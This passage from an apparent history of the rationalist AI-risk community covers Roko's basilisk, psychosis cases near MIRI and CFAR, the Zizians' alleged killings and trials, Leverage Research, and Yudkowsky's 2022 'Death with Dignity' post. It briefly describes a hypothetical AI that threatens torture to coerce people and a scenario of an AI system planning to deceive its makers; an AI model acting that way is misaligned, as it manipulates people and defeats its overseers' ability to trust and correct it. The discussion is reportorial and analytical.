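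The best figures come from a 2016 survey of readers of LessWrong and its offshoot communities, which asked whether they had ever felt any sort of anxiety about the basilisk. Of the 1,606 people who answered, 142 (8.8 percent) said yes, 189 (11.8 percent) said yes but only because they worried about everything, and 79.4 percent said no. "Any sort of anxiety" could mean a single uneasy evening, and people who had left the community in distress were less likely to take the survey. Still, the answers are hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody minded, and they do not suggest a panic.

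Fewer people probably believed the argument than were anxious about it. One member guessed that fewer than ten people on the site believed it, while a larger number avoided the topic just in case, because Yudkowsky had reacted so strongly. Members have since reported cases of psychosis in the community, mostly from later years. Ziz LaSota, who later led a breakaway group, described a related fear that a coalition of hostile AIs would torture her if she kept trying to save the world. Roko's version differed in that trying was the way to avoid punishment.

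### How the ban made it famous

A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added a mocking paragraph about the forbidden idea to RationalWiki, a volunteer-run site that specializes in sarcastic criticism. The editor had inferred from Yudkowsky's reaction that LessWrong's members really did believe the idea, and assured readers of this. The paragraph grew into a separate article. Members could not explain on their own forum what they thought, so for several years their critics supplied the main account of the affair. The critics mistook Roko's argument against Yudkowsky's project for an argument in its favor.

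In 2014 the basilisk appeared in the webcomic *xkcd*, and *Slate* called it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". *Slate* asserted that at least some LessWrong members accepted all of the basilisk's premises, but like other publications, it had little evidence for this apart from the ban. According to the LessWrong thread *Todays xkcd*, when Yudkowsky tried to correct the record on a Reddit forum about the comic, moderators deleted his comment and told him not to pursue a personal vendetta against RationalWiki there. They later restored the comment.

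In 2018 Elon Musk thought of a pun on "Roko's basilisk" that the musician Grimes had already used in a video. Their romance gave journalists another reason to explain the idea. *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together*, published in The Conversation, presents it as humanity's choice between certain obsolescence and the risk of eternal punishment. This is a more compelling story than Roko's, which was about a quarrel over how much donors should give.

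The ban thus drew an audience, since a forbidden idea is more interesting than a bad one, and it seemed to prove that members were afraid. One member had warned at the time that the censorship would make research on safe AI look like a joke, and critics still use the episode that way. *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, a critique of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls the basilisk a belief "even more unhinged than it sounds" and points out that it came from the website of one of the book's authors, Yudkowsky. But the basilisk was someone else's bad argument, which Yudkowsky deleted from his website, and it is not evidence against the argument in his book.

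### The comparison with religion

Readers noticed at once that Roko's AI resembled a god. RationalWiki suggests reading "artificial intelligence" as "God" and "acausal trade" as "prayer". The closest parallel is Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that people should live as believers even if God probably doesn't exist, because the sacrifice is finite and the possible reward or punishment is infinite. The traditional reply is that there are many possible gods, some of whom might punish insincere believers, much as the reply to Roko is that opposite AIs are also possible.

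The anthropologist Beth Singler made the comparison in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018). She treats the expectation of a superintelligence with its own purposes as "implicit religion", a commitment that takes a religious form though its holders don't call it religious. She finds this especially interesting in a community that defines its rationality partly by opposition to religion. In Farsight's interview *Deus in Machina*, she calls the basilisk an "eternal tormentor" and traces much futurist thinking to Western European Protestantism.

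Other scholars have compared hopes and fears about AI with beliefs about the end of the world. In *Apocalyptic AI*, the religious-studies scholar Robert Geraci (2008) identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: alienation from the present world, desire for a new, heavenly one, and the transformation of humans so that they can live there in purified bodies. He found all three in popular books about robotics and AI. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), he argued that the influence of these older traditions led to the belief that people will upload their minds into transcendent machines. Writers still use his comparison, including Thelot (2026) in *The AI Apocalypse*.

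The comparison helps explain why the basilisk frightened people who didn't believe in it. One LessWrong member recalled a milder reaction of the same kind to the sermon about Hell in James Joyce's *A Portrait of the Artist as a Young Man*. The member had always considered Hell absurdly improbable, but it felt more probable to them after they read Joyce's fictional description. People in Christian cultures already know the story of a being who sees everything and judges them after death, so a new version needs little explanation.

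It is harder to show that religion produced the ideas. Any argument about an immensely powerful being and enormous stakes is likely to resemble theology, even if the person making it isn't religious. Singler has some evidence of cultural influence. She cites research on Hindus who connect AI with Kalki, the final incarnation of Vishnu, who they believe will come at the end of the present age. If people interpret AI through whatever tradition surrounds them, Western futurists probably do too. But this is better evidence of how people describe AI than of why they expect it to be powerful.

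The apocalyptic comparison also suits some of the community's beliefs better than others. It fits the young Yudkowsky, who looked forward to a Singularity that would end human limitations. It fits his later view less well, because in the Jewish and Christian apocalypses God wins and the righteous are saved, whereas MIRI expects that by default everyone will die. Singler and Watts (2024), in *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence*, observe that human-level AI always seems to lie in the future, as the Second Coming does for groups that predict it. Yudkowsky's original target date for the Singularity was 2010, the year of Roko's post, and it passed without one. Groups whose prophecies fail tend to postpone them, but since 2010 the forecast dates have mostly moved closer.

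Rationalists point out in reply that LessWrong's members rejected the basilisk for much the same reasons that atheists give for rejecting Pascal's wager. They complain that critics respond to a religious picture of the rationalists' views instead of to what they wrote. They also argue that explaining where a belief came from does not refute it, a point Scott Alexander was still making in 2026.

The complaint is fair with respect to the community's main argument about AI. In that argument, the machine destroys people because they are in its way, whether or not they have heard of it. None of the argument's four steps involves a judge, a copy of a dead person or a threat from the future.

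## Mental breakdowns and breakaway groups in the Bay Area, 2017 to 2026

People talked a great deal about breakdowns after Roko's post, but there is very little evidence that any occurred. Around 2017, however, several people in and near the community did lose touch with reality. One of them, Jessica Taylor (2021), described in detail her two years as a researcher at MIRI and her psychotic episode in October 2017 in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*. She had turned down Google for the lower-paid job at MIRI because she thought the work mattered more. She still counts some of her work there among her best research.

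### What Taylor described

In Taylor's telling, the atmosphere changed in early 2017, when a prominent researcher was persuading people that human-level AI was five to fifteen years away. MIRI's leaders shortened their timelines too, and the institute became secretive. It told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, since a colleague with a secret project might have to admit to having one. Taylor doubted that AI was so close and wanted to publish a blog post estimating when it would arrive. People discouraged her on the ground that an open discussion among rationalists could make AI come sooner. Someone told her that, to disagree, she must think herself better than Yudkowsky at judging how to reason. (She added later that Yudkowsky would reject that style of argument.)

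Her friends were mostly inside the community, and she spent much of her free time on "debugging", in which one person probes another's mind for whatever is holding them back. She gradually began to feel that solving alignment was uniquely her job. That October she took psychedelics as part of trying to fix several deep problems at once. She became convinced that she was intrinsically evil and had destroyed parts of the world with demonic powers. For days she barely moved, afraid of harming the people around her. She spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital and two more in a halfway house, and was severely depressed for months afterward.

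Taylor saw a direct connection between these delusions and her work. She had spent more than a year among people who thought a blog post might help destroy the world, and she came to believe that her own thoughts could do it. In a sequel, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), Taylor added that her job had included thinking about AIs that torture enormous numbers of people. MIRI considered such outcomes unlikely, but bad enough to affect its strategy. While psychotic, Taylor imagined she had created hell.

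This explains the content of her delusions better than their cause. People who become psychotic tend to build their delusions from what already preoccupies them, so an AI researcher's would probably involve AI whatever the trigger. The secrecy and the sense of sole responsibility are more plausible causes, because they put her under strain and made it hard to check her fears with anyone else. Both came partly from the belief that AI was near and dangerous.

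Taylor knew of at least three other people close to MIRI and CFAR who had gone into psychiatric institutions. Another person, who had attended several CFAR events, became paranoid, attacked a mental health worker and stole the worker's car. Taylor also mentioned two suicides connected with a breakaway group. But she did not want to call MIRI a cult. She thought ordinary companies often damage their employees too, and she did not regret choosing MIRI over Google.

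### Michael Vassar and the drugs

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, replied beneath Taylor's post that she had left out the most important part, the role of Michael Vassar, who had once run MIRI but had come to see it and most of society as corrupt. According to Alexander, Vassar and his friends tried to "jailbreak" people from conventional thinking through harsh conversations and, at least sometimes, a lot of psychedelics. He said that the drugs and the paranoia together pushed some of them into psychosis, and that the circle discouraged them from seeking treatment. He also said that most, and perhaps all, of the people Taylor had mentioned had been involved with Vassar's circle or with the group later known as the Zizians. He acknowledged that he lacked hard evidence for some of this.

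Readers found him persuasive. Taylor's post had more than 200 points before his comment and 61 two months later, when the comment had 382.

She replied in *Occupational Infohazards* that Vassar had been a small influence among many. She had taken psychedelics before she knew him well. Friends had looked after her at home for a week and then sent her to a hospital while in contact with Vassar, which does not fit the claim that his circle kept people from treatment. Two other people who had been psychotic and had talked with him a lot also said that he was not the main cause. A third had been fixated on Vassar but had hardly spoken to him. At least two former MIRI employees had become psychotic without much contact with Vassar or the Zizians.

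She also pointed out an inconsistency in Alexander's reasoning. He treated her talk of demons and auras as a possible sign of illness, yet he seemed to believe that Vassar could drive people mad by talking to them, or even to their friends. She argued that if people have that much power over one another's minds, the subject needs serious study, and that otherwise Vassar was a scapegoat. Alexander agreed that this was "very awkward" but said he would rather be somewhat inconsistent than settle the question too early.

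After speaking to Vassar, Alexander added a correction. The two agreed that one part of the community had a cluster of related psychoses around 2017, and that Vassar had influenced some people there but might not have been a central member. Alexander still suspected that Vassar's ideas had unintentionally done harm, which Vassar still denied. A reply from MIRI accepted that Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she remembered them.

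The two accounts conflict less than the quarrel suggests. Both include psychedelics, and Taylor was frightened and had not slept for days, which makes a drug more dangerous. The remaining dispute is over who or what had frightened her.

### Do the cases exceed chance?

Some people in any large group of young adults will become psychotic, so the number of cases in the rationalist community means little without a comparison to other groups. Many members still assume that psychosis is unusually common among them. One of these members, Lopez, complained in *Adele Lopez's Shortform* in 2025 that the community was too relaxed about it.

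Published estimates of the ordinary rate range from roughly 30 to 90 first episodes per 100,000 young adults a year, depending on the country and how broadly researchers define psychosis. At a mid-range rate of 50 per 100,000, the expected number of cases is the number of people times the number of years times 0.0005. Taylor's account contains five cases, counting her own and the one involving the car theft, and most seem to fall between 2017 and 2019. The table gives the number of cases expected at that rate over those three years, and the probability of five or more.

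| Assumed size of the group | Expected cases in three years | Chance of five or more |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.2 | 0.0004% |
| 500 | 0.75 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 2% |
| 3,000 | 4.5 | 47% |

The answer depends almost entirely on the group size in the first column. Taylor was describing the circle immediately around MIRI and CFAR, which suggests a few hundred people, and five cases in a group that small would be very hard to attribute to chance. Five cases in the whole Bay Area community would be ordinary. The assumed rate matters less, though at 90 per 100,000 the 2 percent in the third row becomes 14 percent.

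There is also a risk of defining the group to fit the cases. The person who stole the car worked for neither organization and is on the list because he had attended CFAR events. If attendance is enough to count someone as a case, the first column should also include the many hundreds of other people who attended.

Anna Salamon, who led CFAR for years and had spent about 200 hours trying to understand such episodes, gave a longer list in the discussion that Lopez started. She counted 11 full-blown psychotic or manic episodes, apparently over about ten years, in an extended community of several thousand. By chance alone, 11 would be expected in a group of 2,200, and 15 in a group of 3,000, so the rate in the community as a whole looks unremarkable. It is also about the same as one case in a Mormon congregation, which usually has 200 to 500 people. One member had contrasted the community with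 the Mormon congregation of their childhood, where they knew of only one case.

Salamon pointed out that her list is incomplete. She had probably forgotten some cases and never heard of others. If she knew of only half the cases, the true number would be 22, above the expected 15 but below the 27 that the highest rate would give. Her list may also include people who had been ill before, while the published rates count only first episodes. The list leaves out less severe problems, including the everyday strain of working on large risks.

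The risk is easier to estimate for CFAR's workshops, because the number of participants is known. About 1,800 people have attended events of four and a half days or longer, and CFAR knows of two who had a psychotic or manic episode at one or soon after. If "soon after" means within a month, fewer than 0.1 cases would be expected by chance. Both people had had something milder before, and one had taken cannabis at the workshop. Two cases are few, but they suggest that an intense workshop can set off an episode in someone already prone to them. People who run meditation retreats and self-help courses report the same thing.

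Drugs were involved in at least 5 of Salamon's 11 cases and absent from 3. She was unsure about the rest, which included a person who had spent several weeks on an experimental sleep schedule. Another participant thought people willing to question everything they had grown up with were probably less stable to begin with. Lopez accepted this but replied that something still triggers each episode, and that rationalist ideas often seemed to be part of the trigger. In Salamon's experience, the problem was worst on the edges of the community, in shared houses where most people had no job. This pattern is hard to interpret because losing a job can be an early effect of mental illness as well as a cause.

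### The Zizians

The group the press calls the Zizians came out of the same part of the community. Its apparent leader, Ziz LaSota, is a transgender woman who had wanted to help save the world from AI and had talked at length with Vassar. She rejects the name "Zizian" and denies that she and her friends formed a cult.

LaSota broke with the community partly over the question of her own worth. According to Taylor, leading members encouraged her to consider that she was likely to be "net negative", meaning that she would do the future more harm than good. This was a severe judgment among people who believe that the whole future is at stake. LaSota and her friends came to see MIRI and CFAR as corrupt. In 2019 several of them turned up in masks at a CFAR event to hand out pamphlets against both organizations. The administrators of the camp hosting the event called the police, who sent a SWAT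 team and arrested the protesters. Taylor had first heard that somebody close to CFAR made the call and told the police that the protesters had a gun, which they did not.

Some of the group's beliefs took ordinary rationalist interests to an extreme. Members were vegan because they thought a good person should value all sentient life equally. They believed that each half of the brain contains a separate person, and that someone could tell the two apart by letting one half sleep at a time. Maia Pasek, who was experimenting with this in Poland, decided that one half was good and the other selfish, and later died by suicide. LaSota considered the ideas behind the death an information hazard and made Taylor promise secrecy before telling her about it. Taylor soon told a friend anyway and asked the friend not to spread it. It took her years to notice that calling it an information hazard had obscured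 how someone had died. As with the ban on the basilisk, secrecy made people exposed to the ideas less likely to hear the arguments against them.

The belief with the most serious consequences was that a person should always escalate when threatened. In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (August 2025), Ozy Brennan reports that the Zizians followed an obscure version of decision theory that included this rule. The rule is an extreme version of the refusal to give in that defeats the basilisk, and it is far riskier. It can deter only people who know about it, and a small dispute with someone who probably doesn't, such as a landlord or a border agent, becomes a fight to the death when deterrence fails.

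Brennan, a rationalist, is confident that this theory led to the group's violence, because members had argued for it seriously long before anyone was hurt. One man accused of murder seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog, so she probably didn't control him. But Brennan found no former members to interview and calls any account of the group's inner life speculative. A person already inclined to violence might also find such a theory attractive.

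### Six deaths and the court cases

Authorities link the group to six deaths. In 2022 members allegedly attacked their California landlord, Curtis Lind, and one member died in the fight. On New Year's Eve that year, somebody shot and killed Richard and Rita Zajko, the parents of one member, at their home in Pennsylvania. In January 2025 somebody killed Lind, the main witness to the earlier attack. Three days later, a Border Patrol agent, David Maland, and a group member, Felix Bauckholt, died in a shootout after a traffic stop in Vermont.

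Prosecutors have brought several separate cases.

| Case | Accused | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Lind, 2022 | Two members | Awaiting trial in January 2026 |
| Killing of Lind, 2025 | Maximilian Snyder | Charged, with no trial reported by January 2026 |
| Killing of the Zajkos, 2022 | Michelle Zajko, their daughter | Charged with murder in June 2026; denies it |
| Killing of Maland, 2025 | Teresa Youngblut | Pleaded not guilty; could face the death penalty |
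| Federal gun charge, Maryland | LaSota | Pleaded not guilty; awaiting trial |

The status of the two California cases comes from The Independent's *Members of Zizians group attend hearing ahead of Maryland trespassing trial* and may have changed since. The news reports run to mid-November 2026, and none mentions a conviction for any of the deaths.

*Jack „Ziz” LaSota susține că este abuzat în închisoare* (Moise, 2026) makes clear that nobody has charged LaSota with a killing. Police arrested her in February 2025 with Zajko and a third member, Daniel Blank, after a Maryland landowner complained about people living in trucks on his property. She faces a federal charge of possessing guns while a fugitive, which carries up to 15 years in prison. The case stalled while her lawyers questioned whether she was mentally fit for trial. *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal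 prosecution* (Fenton, 2026) reports that she decided in November 2026 to defend herself. All three also faced state charges of trespassing and of gun and drug possession. Andy Ngo's hostile account, *Zizian trans cult leader Jack LaSota to represent himself*, reports that Maryland suspended its cases against LaSota and Blank, LaSota's in August.

The evidence against Zajko is circumstantial. "We don't have a smoking gun," the district attorney said, in WHYY's *Delco DA charges woman allegedly tied to extremist Zizian group with murder*. Shell casings at her parents' house matched others from her backyard in Vermont, and in an audio recording from outside the house, someone says "Mom". Investigators also found a list of mistakes, such as leaving the casings behind, according to PhillyVoice's *Woman with ties to Zizians, a cultlike extremist group* (2026). Prosecutors believe she had help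 but have not identified anyone. Zajko has suggested in court filings that her father killed her mother and then himself, according to ABC News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026).

In Vermont, prosecutors and the defense disagree about how the shooting began. Prosecutors allege that Youngblut got out of the car and fired without warning during an immigration check, and that agents shot Bauckholt, who was trying to draw a gun. In a motion described in NEPM's *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting* (2026), the defense asserts that the agents already knew Bauckholt's visa was valid and had decided to remove the pair by force on suspicion of smuggling people. The judge held the first hearing in more than a year on September 28, 2026, and scheduled another for November 23, according to Keays (2026), in *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll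 do it’*.

Fear of AI hardly figures in the reported allegations against the group, which concern a landlord, a family quarrel and a traffic stop. News reports do list AI among the group's interests, next to veganism and gender identity. But nobody has accused the group of attacking an AI company or a researcher, unlike the man outside the community who attacked the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026. AI mattered more at an earlier stage, when it drew LaSota to the Bay Area's rationalists and gave her followers a reason to believe that their choices were enormously important. One person who knew the group told Brennan that this belief made small things seem very big, and made a gunfight with the police seem no bigger than an argument about who washed the dishes.

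### Leverage Research and why such groups form

Brennan counted perhaps half a dozen rationalist groups with very strange beliefs. Some seem to have done no harm, but others left members traumatized. The best comparison with the Zizians is Leverage Research, a Bay Area organization that ended in its original form around 2019, though it killed no one. Its main project was a theory of the mind, not AI. The founder, Geoff Anders, proposed that people could fix their problems by charting how their goals and beliefs fitted together. Staff spent hours debugging one another, and the plan for saving the world depended on turning young recruits into people like Elon Musk. One supervisor told a recruit that Anders was probably the greatest philosopher ever.

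When the theory proved incomplete, some staff turned to massage-like "bodywork" and came to believe that harmful mental processes, which they called demons, could pass from one person to another. The term was a metaphor at first, but many gradually took it literally, until even deciding whose turn it was to buy groceries meant working around colleagues' beliefs in magic. Rival factions eventually fought each other with occult rituals. Brennan's interviewees could not name a single wrongdoer. A trainer who broke someone down in a six-hour session might be unable to sleep because of panic attacks from a session she had undergone herself.

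Brennan interviewed ten people connected with such groups, including Leverage and Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival, and found several causes.

The trouble starts with a promise. The Sequences imply that there is an art of thinking better, and that whoever learns it can solve their problems and join the few who will shape humanity's future. This appeals most to people whose lives are going badly. When they arrive they find ordinary people with ordinary advice, and some go looking for a group that offers more. The promise was not confined to the fringes: Taylor once asked a CFAR instructor whether the idea was to improve yourself until you became Elon Musk, and the instructor said yes. (Salamon later explained that some people had hoped for this but that CFAR usually accepted people as they were.)

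Isolation then removes the people who might object. Leverage's staff lived together and dated each other, and the organization handled their mail. Its research groups kept secrets from one another, so the sensible ones could not restrain the others. Outsiders added to the isolation by asking staff at parties to defend Leverage, so staff went to fewer parties. According to Brennan, when a follower complained to the leader of Black Lotus, he asked several others for their opinion and sent whoever agreed with him to talk to the complainer.

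The remaining cause is the belief that the group's work will decide the future. Someone who expects AI to cause human extinction but is too ill or disorganized to help prevent it may do almost anything to repair their own mind. They may also put up with a lot from a leader who claims to be indispensable. Rationalists admire people who take ideas seriously and act on them even when that means breaking rules. Brennan shares this admiration but thinks it makes a wrong idea much more dangerous.

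The same belief can also be good for people. Mike Blume was depressed and unemployed when he moved into Benton House, an early rationalist group house. He got out of bed in the mornings by telling himself that the future of the universe depended on it. The community helped him learn useful skills and become less depressed, and he now works as a programmer and donates to AI safety. Brennan concludes that groups stay healthy when they have a task that can visibly fail, and go wrong when they spend their days discussing their own psychology. The best evidence is Leverage, where the staff who worked on a cryptocurrency did fairly well and those who held ten-hour debugging sessions did badly, although they had the same founder and the same grand mission. The comparison isn't perfect, because troubled people may have preferred the debugging.

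Brennan's interviews can't show that rationalists form such groups more often than other people do, because Brennan knew many of the interviewees personally and chose groups that had already gone wrong. Very long conversations about feelings have also long been common in the Bay Area. One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anyone else, only more interesting to read about.

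### Is the whole community a cult?

Outsiders often call the whole movement a "cult". Taylor encountered this worry when she joined MIRI in 2015, but it did not trouble her because she thought an unusual belief could still be reasonable. Nirit Weiss-Blatt (2025), a critic of alarm about AI, opens a long essay on the community with Taylor's arrival at MIRI and calls Yudkowsky its leader. Cade Metz of *The New York Times*, who was writing a book on the subject, compared belief in the Singularity to religion.

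A longtime member, Zack Davis, answered Metz in a series of emails in 2025. Davis argued that people looking for a religion would have followed the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose writing about immortality and superintelligence suits a religion much better. He said Yudkowsky attracted people because engineers found his reasoning credible. Davis may well be right about why people joined, but whether a group is a cult depends more on how it treats people after they join.

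Cults usually have a leader who controls members' lives. Yudkowsky has great intellectual authority, and he banned a subject from his forum for five years, but he does not tell members where to live or whom to see. According to Brennan, he has stayed out of community-building, surrounds himself with people who disagree with him and discourages social isolation. Salamon doubts that anyone leads the community as a priest leads a parish. Deference was stronger inside MIRI. Taylor recalled that Salamon objected to Vassar causing a colleague to "downvote Eliezer in his head", because the community would then no longer agree on its leaders. Salamon said years later that she had been worried about bias.

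Cults also make it hard to leave, but rationalists are free to go, as the post-rationalists did. Nobody pressed Taylor to sign a promise of silence when she resigned, although MIRI had pressed members to sign one years earlier during a legal dispute. Someone whose job, home and friends are all in the community can still lose a lot by leaving. Taylor had grown distant from her family and older friends, but one former CFAR employee reported that friendships outside the community had become stronger during the job. Leverage supplied almost everything for its employees, and some who left found themselves helpless.

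The community tolerates dissent better than its reputation suggests. Members publicly dispute the central forecasts, and Taylor published an essay in 2019 called "The AI Timelines Scam". LessWrong hosted her account of MIRI, and hundreds of readers voted for it. Alexander barred Vassar from his blog's meetups but continued to talk to him, and publicly corrected his own accusations. But Taylor waited four years to write her account because she feared the reaction. She had paranoid fantasies about a MIRI executive assassinating her. She would have bet heavily against that happening, but her fear of lesser retaliation was more realistic, and MIRI had discouraged her from publishing even a forecast.

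By these tests, the movement as a whole is not a cult. Black Lotus had a controlling leader, and parts of Leverage had most of the other features. MIRI in 2017 was somewhere between those groups and an ordinary workplace, with more secrecy and deference than was healthy for at least one employee. Alexander would not call even Vassar's circle a cult, partly because he expected someone to produce a checklist that it didn't meet.

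Because the community has no leader, nobody is responsible for the people on its edges. Salamon used to keep track of members in crisis and find others to care for them, but she mostly stopped around 2018, when the community had grown too large and she had less energy. The organization that now runs LessWrong bans people from its events for bad behavior, but it can't keep them out of shared houses, where the residents may have read the same essays and consider themselves rationalists too.

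## "Death with Dignity", 2022, and how members tried to live with the forecast

On April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky told LessWrong's readers that humanity was almost certain to lose to AI and that they should help it die with a little more dignity. His title, "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy", made this sound like official MIRI policy. The post drew more than 500 comments, and over the next few years members wrote a great deal about how to live with the forecast.

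### What he meant by dignity

Yudkowsky thought nobody had an approach to alignment that could work in the time left, and the companies would not stop. He imagined a researcher at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, finding hints that a system might be planning to deceive its makers. Managers would ask what to do, and nobody would know. The hints would be uncertain and rivals close behind, so the managers would carry on. Even if DeepMind and its competitor Anthropic both stopped, he expected Facebook's researchers to destroy the world about a year later.

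Yudkowsky feared that people who needed to expect success would give up or start deceiving themselves, so he offered them a goal they could still reach. He measured dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival. If the probability of survival is *p*, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and each doubling of the odds is worth one bit of dignity. Raising the probability from 0.1 to 0.2 percent adds about one bit, and so does raising it from 50 to 67 percent. Ten bits would raise a 0.1 percent chance to about 50 percent. He agreed that enough dignity would, in principle, mean survival, but he told readers not to set their hearts on it.

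The best plan is the same under this measure, because anything that raises the odds also raises the probability, but a small improvement feels different. Adding a tenth of a percentage point to humanity's chances seems like almost nothing, yet on Yudkowsky's scale it may count as much as adding 17 points in a more hopeful world.

### The case against desperate acts

People who expect to die anyway may feel free to try anything, and Yudkowsky spends much of the post trying to talk them out of it. Some may reason that everyone is doomed unless some convenient assumption is true, so they may as well act as if it is. Yudkowsky replied that people rarely do this only once. A plan that needs three independent assumptions, each with a 20 percent chance of being true, has less than a 1 percent chance of working, and its inventor is planning for a world that almost certainly doesn't exist. He argued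 that to benefit from unexpected luck, people have to be paying attention to the real world when it comes.

He was equally opposed to breaking ordinary moral rules for the cause. He wrote that some people who imagine robbing a bank to help the poor count the money as a good consequence but forget to count what happens to a society where people rob banks. He advised them to stop calculating and rely on their sense of right and wrong. Hopelessness made the case for crime even weaker, since the crime wouldn't save anyone: "My ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure." Lying to keep the public calm would destroy the trust that people would need if a real chance appeared. He also told readers not to run through the streets wailing, because it would make the belief look foolish, though he accepted that they might break down in their bedroom or with a trusted friend.

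This reasoning works only if the unethical plan is likely to fail. The post's only answer to a reader who is sure a plan would work is advice to distrust that certainty. In the comments, one reader argued that people should break moral rules for even a tiny gain in the odds, and proposed wiring an electrode to a researcher's pleasure center and letting a colleague control it. Another thought a world war might be a good thing if it destroyed enough computer chip factories. Other members objected to both. Yudkowsky had admitted in the post that some of his self-described fans might not be safe to be around and that he had failed to teach them what he knew. He published it anyway because he thought years of trying not to alarm people had achieved nothing.

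### How much of it was a joke

At the end of the post, an imaginary questioner asks whether it is all an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky answers, "Why, of course!" and adds that it may also preview what he will have to say later. He meant this answer to let readers who might otherwise panic dismiss the post as a joke. When the questioner asks which version to believe, he tells them to work out what is true.

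In a comment that Yudkowsky approved, the MIRI employee who had run the 2021 survey of people working on AI risk explained that only the title and the final exchange were jokes. The "0%" chance was loose language, the employee wrote, but the pessimism was sincere. The employee added that MIRI had not given up and did not require its researchers to share Yudkowsky's view. The five researchers who had answered the survey gave chances of disaster ranging from 66 to 98 percent.

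Because the post was ambiguous, readers who took it seriously could not tell whether MIRI still had a plan, and one reported that some people felt "hung out to dry". MIRI's real change of strategy came in early 2024, when it announced that it would turn to public communication.

### The reaction on LessWrong

Some readers were relieved. One compared the post to falling out of an illusion and finding solid ground. Another imagined someone who has devoted their life to building a time machine and can't bear to admit that it won't work, but who can build something useful once they do. The post also prompted some people to try to help. One reader had assumed that the experts had the problem under control, learned otherwise, and set aside four days to see whether they could contribute.

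Others found it crushing. One reader, whom the post had brought to tears, asked MIRI for guidance on mental health and guessed, without data, that such thoughts were badly hurting 10 to 40 percent of AI researchers. Another reply, which several members praised, opened with an obscenity and complained that trying to die with dignity was emotionally the same as giving up. Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI risk, made a similar complaint in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. In the card game Magic: The Gathering, an "out" is a card that could still win a losing game, and a good player plays for it. Ladish thought that the two attitudes led to the same actions but that his sounded less like lying in a hospital bed. The comparison is weak because a card player knows what is in the deck. Someone who bets everything on an imagined out for humanity may be making the convenient assumption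 that Yudkowsky warned against.

A third group disputed the forecast. One critic asked how Yudkowsky could know that imperfect alignment would be fatal in every likely kind of AI when nobody understood most of the possible kinds. The critic also predicted that if the first very capable AIs did no great harm, people would laugh at Yudkowsky and ignore later warnings. A member said this was already happening in their family, where a brother had decided not to worry about AI because Yudkowsky struck him as an alarmist with a cult. Even the MIRI employee acknowledged that most people working full-time on alignment gave far lower probabilities of disaster.

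### Advice on coping

Later that month, in *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem*, Scammell and DivineMango (2022) collected the advice members were giving one another. They expanded the list a year later. Much of the advice is contradictory, and they warned that what helps one person may harm another.

The alignment researcher TurnTrout argued that mood and probability are separate, and that no theory of rational action says someone who expects a terrible future must be miserable now. This is correct, since gloom doesn't make a forecast more accurate, but it is easier to accept than to practice. Yudkowsky had defended sadness in an earlier essay, arguing that it is rational to feel something when terrible things happen. The two positions are compatible if sadness is a reasonable response but not a duty, though some members seem to treat it as one. One member worried that their calm meant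 they didn't really believe in the danger, so they tried picturing the catastrophe and felt only a quiet sorrow.

Guilt is a common problem among people who think the future depends on them. Salamon had talked to a few hundred people as they came to take these scenarios seriously, and she thought the process was often more disruptive than losing a childhood religion. People asked themselves whether they could ever again justify buying a hot cocoa. They went to the beach because rest was on their to-do list, and could not enjoy it.

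Nate Soares of MIRI wrote a long series called *Replacing Guilt* for such people. He argued that guilt has no further use once a person has learned from a mistake, and that they should then choose the available action most likely to lead to the future they want. Duncan Sabien, in *A Way to Be Okay*, advised people to judge themselves by whether they had done their best, so that even extinction would not mean they had failed. Soares holds that only results count in the end, while Sabien wants people to stop basing their self-respect on results they can't control. Sabien's advice is kinder to someone with little influence over AI. But a very conscientious person can always think of something more they might have done, so "my best" may become as harsh a standard as success.

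Many members recommended action. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, wrote that the difficulty of the problem excited him, as a cliff excites a climber. Work eases helplessness, but it may do so without reducing the danger, and it can exhaust people. Salamon compared overwork to borrowing from the future, which makes sense in a short emergency but not in one that may last for decades. A climate activist who commented on Yudkowsky's post had seen the same problem. Burnout had become such a threat that their movement now organized training to prevent it and encouraged people to choose tasks they could keep up for ten years. In the activist's experience, people didn't need optimism to keep going.

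Members gave less advice about meditation. Gretta Duleba, who wrote a companion to Sabien's post, recommended presence and acceptance. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post proposed recording the brain activity of about a thousand people in the jhanas, states of deep happiness that practiced meditators can reach at will, and inducing the same activity in alignment researchers with a brain implant. The commenter reasoned that people who already felt content might work better. Ordinary meditation is more practical, though intensive retreats carry a risk of psychosis, as CFAR's workshops did.

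Scammell and DivineMango told anyone in a crisis to see a professional. One member thought the problem looked like an anxiety disorder and so was well suited to cognitive behavioral therapy, which teaches people to examine frightening thoughts and change the habits that keep those thoughts going. A therapist and a rationalist may disagree about whether a thought is exaggerated, but they can often work on the habits without settling that. One researcher who couldn't sleep had been reading *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book about existential risk, in bed. After a partner pointed this out, the researcher stopped, slept well and went on working on AI.

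### Yudkowsky's own methods

Journalists often ask Yudkowsky how he is coping with the end of the world. In December 2025, he described three methods in *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* and predicted that hardly anyone would be able to copy them.

The first comes from writing fiction. A character who goes mad as the world ends is a cliché, and Yudkowsky doesn't want to be one. The second is to remember that the end of the world is not about him. He recalled someone who had believed they were about to build a human-level AI, met him, and then agonized over having nearly destroyed the world. He thought this person had merely found a new way to be the main character. He said he had made no great show of regret about his own early efforts to speed up AI, although he wrote a series of essays about them in 2008.

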